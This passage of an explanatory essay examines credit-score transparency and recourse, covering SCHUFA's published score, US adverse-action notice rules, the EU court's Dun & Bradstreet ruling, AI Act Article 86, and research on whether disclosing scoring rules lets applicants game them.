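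### A score that people can calculate

SCHUFA has since published its formula. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 pieces of data, according to the bank BBVA's guide *The new SCHUFA score*. Each criterion earns points, which add up to a total between 100 and 999. SCHUFA says that people can now work out their own scores without knowing statistics.

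Complaints have continued since publication. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv), describes cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. Some had lost points although their finances hadn't changed, and got only general answers when they asked why. Others complained that they had lost points for switching to a cheaper bank or phone company. One man with more than €300,000 in savings and no debts had a score of 695, which he considered damaging. The federation selected these cases because they stood out, so they don't show how common such problems are.

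Some people said they felt forced to consider the score before they switched providers or signed a contract. The basic model predicts this response when a rule is public. If someone keeps an expensive bank account only to protect her score, she pays for it every month without becoming more likely to repay a loan.

Publishing how a score is calculated also doesn't reveal how banks decide whether to lend. SCHUFA notes that banks use the score alongside other data, and each bank decides what score it wants. A borrower can calculate that she has 640 points and see how she might get 660, but she can't tell whether 660 would be enough.

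### Reasons and recourse

A reason for rejection identifies something that counted against the applicant but, unlike recourse, need not show her what to change. American law, which has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s, illustrates the difference.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it turns her down, it must send her an adverse-action notice that either gives the reasons or tells her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be the main ones, and they must be specific, so the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

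The official commentary on Regulation B requires little more than the name of each factor. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant has lived at her address for too short a time. The commentary also suggests ways to pick the main reasons from a scoring system, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed.

Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant has 180.

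| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 60 | −30 |
| Level of debt | 60 | 70 | −10 |
| Payment record | 90 | 70 | +20 |

Her notice would give the length of her credit history as the first reason and her level of debt as the second. Both reasons are true, but she can lengthen her credit history only by waiting, perhaps for years, while paying off $3,000 of debt might earn her the missing 20 points this month. The lender has obeyed the law but withheld recourse, because the notice doesn't tell her this and directs her first to the factor she can't speed up.

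Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants whose credit reports contain mistakes. An applicant rejected because of her credit report can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the report wrongly shows a missed payment, correcting it may be enough to get her approved. The correction makes the lender's information more accurate without giving other applicants a tactic to copy.

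### Reasons from complex algorithms

Reasons are harder to identify when a lender uses machine learning, because hundreds of features may interact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023, it added in another circular that lenders can't simply pick the closest item from the regulation's sample list of reasons. If an algorithm penalized an applicant for what she bought or where she shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

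The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on either circular should check whether it is still in effect. The circulars only interpret the Act and Regulation B, which require lenders to give specific reasons whatever technology they use, so that duty remains even if the circulars were withdrawn.

Even a very specific reason for a rejection may not give the applicant recourse. An applicant who learns that her purchases at a certain kind of shop counted against her could shop elsewhere, or pay in cash, without becoming a safer borrower. Lenders therefore have reason to avoid such features, since the law requires them to name any feature that is one of the main causes of a rejection.

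### The European right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes an important decision about them without human involvement. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if a company relies on it heavily. The Court explained what the person must be told in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025).

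The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for an explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. When she pressed for more, Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret.

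The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or listing every step of the calculation. It also can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain any difference between the good result it had reported to her and the one that had lost her the contract.

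The judgment comes closest to recourse in one paragraph, where the Court said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far changes in her data would have led to a different result. The paragraph permits this explanation but doesn't require it, and the changes need not be ones a person can make. An expert in the case listed date of birth, address and sex among the data that might have gone into the score. Telling the customer that she would have passed if she were ten years older could satisfy the paragraph, but she couldn't act on it. The paragraph also concerns a decision already made, so it doesn't guarantee that the same change would succeed next time.

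The Court asked for no more because it held that the explanation mainly serves to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. To do that, the customer needs to know how the company reached its result, but she doesn't need to know the easiest way to get a different one.

The Court held that a company can't withhold an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret, and that a country can't pass a law, as Austria had, that generally puts trade secrets above the right to an explanation. But the applicant has no automatic right to see the secret. The company must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant should get.

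This gives a court some of the control over vagueness that Hikri and Rosenfeld wanted regulators to have. It also lets someone outside the company check an explanation against the real rule without publishing the rule. But whatever the court passes on to the applicant can still leak.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

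The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026 and that the change postponed only certain duties and types of system. Article 86 is outside the chapter on duties for high-risk systems, so it appears to have applied since that date. But the rules for listed high-risk systems such as credit scoring will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A lender could argue that its system doesn't legally count as high-risk until then, which would leave the right to an explanation with little effect for another year.

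Loan applicants in the EU may not need to rely on Article 86. A new consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets them ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and for a person to review it. Germany's implementing law also contains new rules on scoring. In June 2026, vzbv still considered it unclear how people would learn what effect a score had on their application for a loan or phone contract.

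| Law | What a rejected person can get | Does it require recourse? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The specific main reasons | No |
| GDPR, after the 2025 judgment | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | No, but saying how different data would have changed the result may be enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |

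None of these laws stops a lender from changing its rule after explaining a rejection, so even good advice could be out of date by the time the applicant reapplies.

### How often disclosure leads to gaming

Companies and public agencies often say that they can't reveal more about their decision systems because people would game them. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that this is true in far fewer cases than these organizations claim, and set out three things to check before accepting the argument.

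- **The link between the feature and the goal.** Gaming is possible only if the rule uses a proxy that can change while the thing it stands for stays the same.
- **How easily people can change the feature.** Applicants can rarely alter a lender's data directly, so they usually have to change the behaviour that the data record.
- **Whether the change leads to worse decisions.** If people become more deserving, or correct a mistake that the algorithm would have made about them, their response to disclosure is useful.

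Colombia's score meets all three conditions. Owning little is only a proxy for being poor, officials could change the answers, and the false scores probably diverted money from people in greater need. But it meets the second condition only because officials had access to the data, which applicants rarely have. The Kenyan experiment also fits, since people could easily send more texts and doing so didn't raise their incomes. A rule based on years of punctual payment would probably fail the second condition, because the easiest way to build such a record is to pay on time.

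The dispute in Austria also supports their point that decision-makers have their own reasons for secrecy. Dun & Bradstreet invoked a trade secret in a case where the Austrian court saw clear signs that the information the company had given the customer was wrong. More openness would have helped her challenge a possible error, whether or not anyone could have gamed the score.

Cofone and Strandburg offer a framework but don't count how many real systems meet the conditions, so "fewer than is claimed" is a reasoned judgment. Adverse-action notices give it some support, since American lenders have used them to give reasons for their decisions for about half a century and still rely on credit scores. This evidence is weak, though, because the reasons are often too brief to help someone cheat much.

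Their argument is also stronger for general disclosure than for recourse. They point out that the complexity of machine-learning systems makes gaming harder, since a person who sees hundreds of inputs can't easily work out which to change. Recourse removes that difficulty because the decision-maker names the change. A bank could safely publish a long list of the features it uses and still have reason to worry about telling an applicant by letter exactly how to pass. Whether the worry is justified depends on the recommended change, and their three tests apply to that change too.

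Cofone and Strandburg add that decision-makers can often build rules that are harder to game rather than keep weak ones secret. This is good advice, but it can leave applicants with less they can do to improve their results. The age of someone's oldest credit card, which one complaint to the German advice centres mentioned, is hard to fake because it changes only with time. For the same reason, a 22-year-old who complained that his short credit history counted against him can do little except wait, even after reading SCHUFA's full formula.
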